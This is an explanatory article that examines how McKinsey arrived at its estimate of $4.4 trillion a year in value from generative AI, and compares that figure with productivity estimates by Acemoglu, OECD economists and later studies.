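The 2023 team started from McKinsey's database of ways to use AI and drew on more than 100 experts in industries and business functions. They settled on 63 use cases in 16 functions. A use case is a targeted application of AI to one business problem with a measurable result. For example, using AI to write personalized marketing emails could make content cheaper and increase sales.

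The team then estimated how much each use case would be worth per year if it were adopted throughout the world economy as it was in 2022. McKinsey calls the result "value potential". It isn't a forecast, and McKinsey doesn't say when it would be reached.

Some use cases raise revenue rather than cut costs, and McKinsey counted these as savings on existing spending. For example, if companies spend $100 billion on advertising and AI lets them win the same customers for $90 billion, the value is $10 billion, whatever happens to any one company's sales. This is a sensible precaution, because companies often win new customers from one another. McKinsey also left out new kinds of products and services.

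According to McKinsey, the 63 use cases would add 15 to 40 percent to the $11.0 trillion to $17.7 trillion a year that other AI and analytics could be worth. That range updates an earlier one of $9.5 trillion to $15.4 trillion, which McKinsey dates to 2017 and MGI published in 2018. The 15 percent comes from dividing the low estimate for the use cases ($2.6 trillion) by the high estimate for other AI and analytics ($17.7 trillion), and the 40 percent comes from dividing the high estimate ($4.4 trillion) by the low one ($11.0 trillion). Dividing low by low or high by high gives about 25 percent. McKinsey's wider range therefore requires one estimate to be too high while the other is too low, which is unlikely if McKinsey valued both in much the same way.

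### Work activities

McKinsey's other method, which MGI first used in 2017, starts from jobs. The team broke about 850 occupations into more than 2,100 activities, such as "communicating with others about operational plans", and estimated when technology could perform each one. In an interview with McKinsey, Chui said the data covered 47 countries with about 80 percent of the world's workforce. The team then modeled how quickly employers would adopt the technology, given local wages, the time needed to build products and the usual slow spread of new tools. In these scenarios, half of today's work activities are automated at some point between 2030 and 2060.

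This method also counts small gains that no use case covers, such as a manager summarizing a long email thread. McKinsey added these gains to those from the use cases, removed the overlap and arrived at $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion a year for generative AI.

| What McKinsey counted in 2023 | Value potential (trillions of dollars a year) |
|---|---|
| Generative AI, 63 use cases | 2.6–4.4 |
| Generative AI, including wider gains at work | 6.1–7.9 |
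| Other AI and analytics | 11.0–17.7 |
| All AI | 17.1–25.6 |

McKinsey also used its work on occupations to estimate that generative AI could add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth through 2040. That would leave productivity about 2 to 11 percent higher in 2040 than it would otherwise be. The estimate assumes that workers spend the time they save on other work that is at least as productive.

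### What changed in 2025

The superagency report gives only the top of the range, "$4.4 trillion in added productivity growth potential", so readers can't see that McKinsey's own estimate could be 40 percent smaller. But the report also leaves out "annually", which understates the estimate by making a yearly benefit look like a one-time sum.

"Growth" is also the wrong word for the $4.4 trillion, which is a one-time rise in the level of productivity. If new software cuts a company's costs by $1 million a year, its productivity rises once and then stays at the higher level. McKinsey did estimate an effect on growth in 2023, a much less striking 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year.

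By 2025 McKinsey's list of use cases had grown from 63 to more than 250, but the report gives no new valuation. Scaling up the old valuation would be unreliable, because many of the new use cases may save the same hours as the original 63.

McKinsey also uses the 2023 values to argue that some industries spend too little on AI for what they could gain. But an industry's value potential depends partly on its size. In the 2023 study, retail and consumer goods could gain $400 billion to $660 billion a year and banking $200 billion to $340 billion, yet McKinsey named banking among the industries with the most to gain relative to revenue. Even a large potential gain relative to revenue wouldn't prove that a company should spend more, because it doesn't measure what the next dollar spent on AI would return.

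The report repeats another 2023 result, that four functions account for about three-quarters of the value: customer operations, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development. The result applies only to generative AI. Manufacturing and supply chains had ranked high in McKinsey's earlier work on AI and fell mainly because the 2023 list excluded most numerical and optimization tasks. A factory owner who applies the result to all AI could conclude that AI has little to offer on the factory floor.

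### Economists' estimates

The best-known skeptical estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), in which the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu multiplies the share of work that AI will affect by the average cost saving on that work. He estimates that about 20 percent of US labor tasks are exposed to AI and that companies could profitably use it for 23 percent of those within ten years. The average cost saving is 14.4 percent, based on experiments in which AI cut labor costs by 27 percent. Multiplying the three gives 0.66 percent, his upper limit for the ten-year gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to labor and capital combined. The limit falls to 0.53 percent if AI helps less with tasks that are hard to learn. With the extra investment that AI brings, GDP would rise by about 1 percent.

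World output in 2022 was roughly $100 trillion, so $4.4 trillion is a little over 4 percent of it, about four times Acemoglu's GDP estimate. Most of the difference comes from his estimate that companies will use AI for only 23 percent of exposed tasks. If they used it for all of them, as McKinsey assumes for its use cases, Acemoglu's formula would give a gain of 2.9 percent, inside McKinsey's range of 2.6 to 4.4 percent. The two calculations differ mainly in how much AI they assume companies will adopt, and only Acemoglu's was meant to predict adoption.

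The 23 percent figure may well be too low for generative AI. It comes from a study of computer vision, where a company may have to build a system for each task, whereas an employee can open a chatbot and start typing. Acemoglu acknowledges that generative AI doesn't seem to require huge investments by its users.

Most newer estimates are higher. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) draws on OECD work and concludes that AI could add 0.3 to 0.7 points a year to US TFP growth over the next decade. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, an OECD paper by Filippucci and others, estimates that labor productivity gains 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in the countries most exposed to AI. The economists adapted Acemoglu's method and tried slow, medium and fast adoption, according to SUERF's brief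 of the same title. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.68 to 1.3 points, as reported in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026).

The highest of these estimates, about 20 percent over ten years, comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a study of how much newer models help with consulting, data analysis and management tasks. The study also uses Acemoglu's formula, multiplying 19.9 percent of tasks by a productivity boost of 175 percent and by labor's 57 percent share of costs. But the second number in the formula should be a cost saving, which can't exceed 100 percent. If a 175 percent boost means 2.75 times as much work per hour, labor costs fall by about 64 percent and the result is closer to 7 percent. The calculation also leaves out Acemoglu's 23 percent, so it assumes that companies will use AI for every exposed task.

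Compounding the yearly figures over ten years makes the estimates easier to compare.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain after ten years (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US TFP | At most 0.66 |
| McKinsey, 2023 growth estimate | World labor productivity | 1–6 |
| Filippucci and colleagues | US TFP | 3–7 |
| *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* | Labor productivity in the most exposed G7 countries | 4–14 |
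| Aghion and Bunel | TFP | 7–14 |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | Overall productivity | About 20 |

Compared with these, a one-time gain of 4 percent isn't extravagant. Several economists expect a larger gain within a decade, even without full adoption, though their figures are mostly for rich countries, where AI should spread faster than in the world as a whole.

Writers who compare the estimates often get them wrong. The Next Web's *McKinsey's new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* compares the $4.4 trillion with Acemoglu's 0.5 percent and calls the gap "a hundredfold difference". But 0.5 percent of world output is about $500 billion, so the gap is closer to ninefold. Acemoglu's own introduction attributes McKinsey's total for all AI, $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion, to generative AI alone. In *A new look at the economics of AI*, an article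 for MIT's business school, Walsh writes that global GDP would grow by that amount "annually", which would require a $100 trillion economy to grow by 17 to 26 percent every year.

### Too high or too low

The main reason to think $4.4 trillion is too high is that it assumes full adoption. Some companies will find that a use case costs more than it saves, and others will buy a tool that their staff ignore. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, only 37 percent of respondents reported any effect on profit. OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* describes how hard it is to detect AI's effect in official productivity statistics, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* calls the evidence for whole economies "early and mixed".

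However, some early evidence suggests that Acemoglu's estimate is too low. The Next Web reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis measured a total of 1.9 percent excess productivity growth since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Nobody has established how much of that growth AI caused, but if it was even half, the United States has already had roughly the GDP gain that Acemoglu expected over ten years.

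McKinsey's estimate could be too low as well, because it is based on what AI could do in early 2023, when GPT-4 had just come out. The models of 2026 are far more capable, and many can carry out long tasks on their own. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40 percent of respondents at large organizations were scaling AI agents. McKinsey's analysts have been too cautious about AI before. The McKinsey Global Institute once gave 2027 as the earliest year when technology might match the median person at understanding language, but in 2023 McKinsey moved that date up to 2023.

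The $4.4 trillion also leaves out benefits to consumers. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026, generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to U.S. consumers beyond what they paid for it.

These errors have opposite effects on the estimate, and nobody knows which is larger. Better models make full adoption more valuable, but they don't ensure that companies will achieve it.

### McKinsey's newer estimates

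McKinsey has since published two estimates that depend less on full adoption. The more recent, from October 2026, is $2.52 trillion a year worldwide, just below the bottom of the 2023 range. It covers only selected workplace tasks where AI is cost-effective, according to EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026). If AI cost 30 percent more, the value would fall by about a third, to $1.67 trillion. The 2023 calculation couldn't show this effect because McKinsey assumed companies would adopt every use case. Prokerala's *AI could create $2.5 trillion in annual value globally* (2026) puts the US share at $960 billion, or $640 billion at the higher cost, and notes that McKinsey calls this a modeled scenario rather than a prediction.

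MGI's estimate is much larger. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) calculates that automation could generate about $2.9 trillion a year in the United States alone by 2030. Yee and Chui, who co-wrote *Superagency*, both worked on it. The figure is tied to a specific year and assumes a midpoint scenario for how quickly employers will adopt the technology, so it is closer to a forecast than the $4.4 trillion is. MGI says it still depends on companies preparing their people and redesigning whole workflows rather than single tasks.

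MGI also counted far more than generative AI. It uses "agents" for machines that automate nonphysical work and "robots" for those that automate physical work, whether or not they run on AI. Existing technology could in theory automate 57 percent of US work hours, 44 points through agents and 13 through robots. MGI stresses that this is not a forecast of job losses and that adoption could take decades.

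Even so, $2.9 trillion is nearly a tenth of US GDP. If all of it were new output, the economy would have to grow almost 2 percentage points faster every year until 2030, well above the OECD economists' fastest scenario. The $2.9 trillion is also three times McKinsey's later US estimate of $960 billion. The two estimates cover different technologies and tasks and treat cost differently, so the lower one doesn't mean that AI's value fell by two-thirds in a year.
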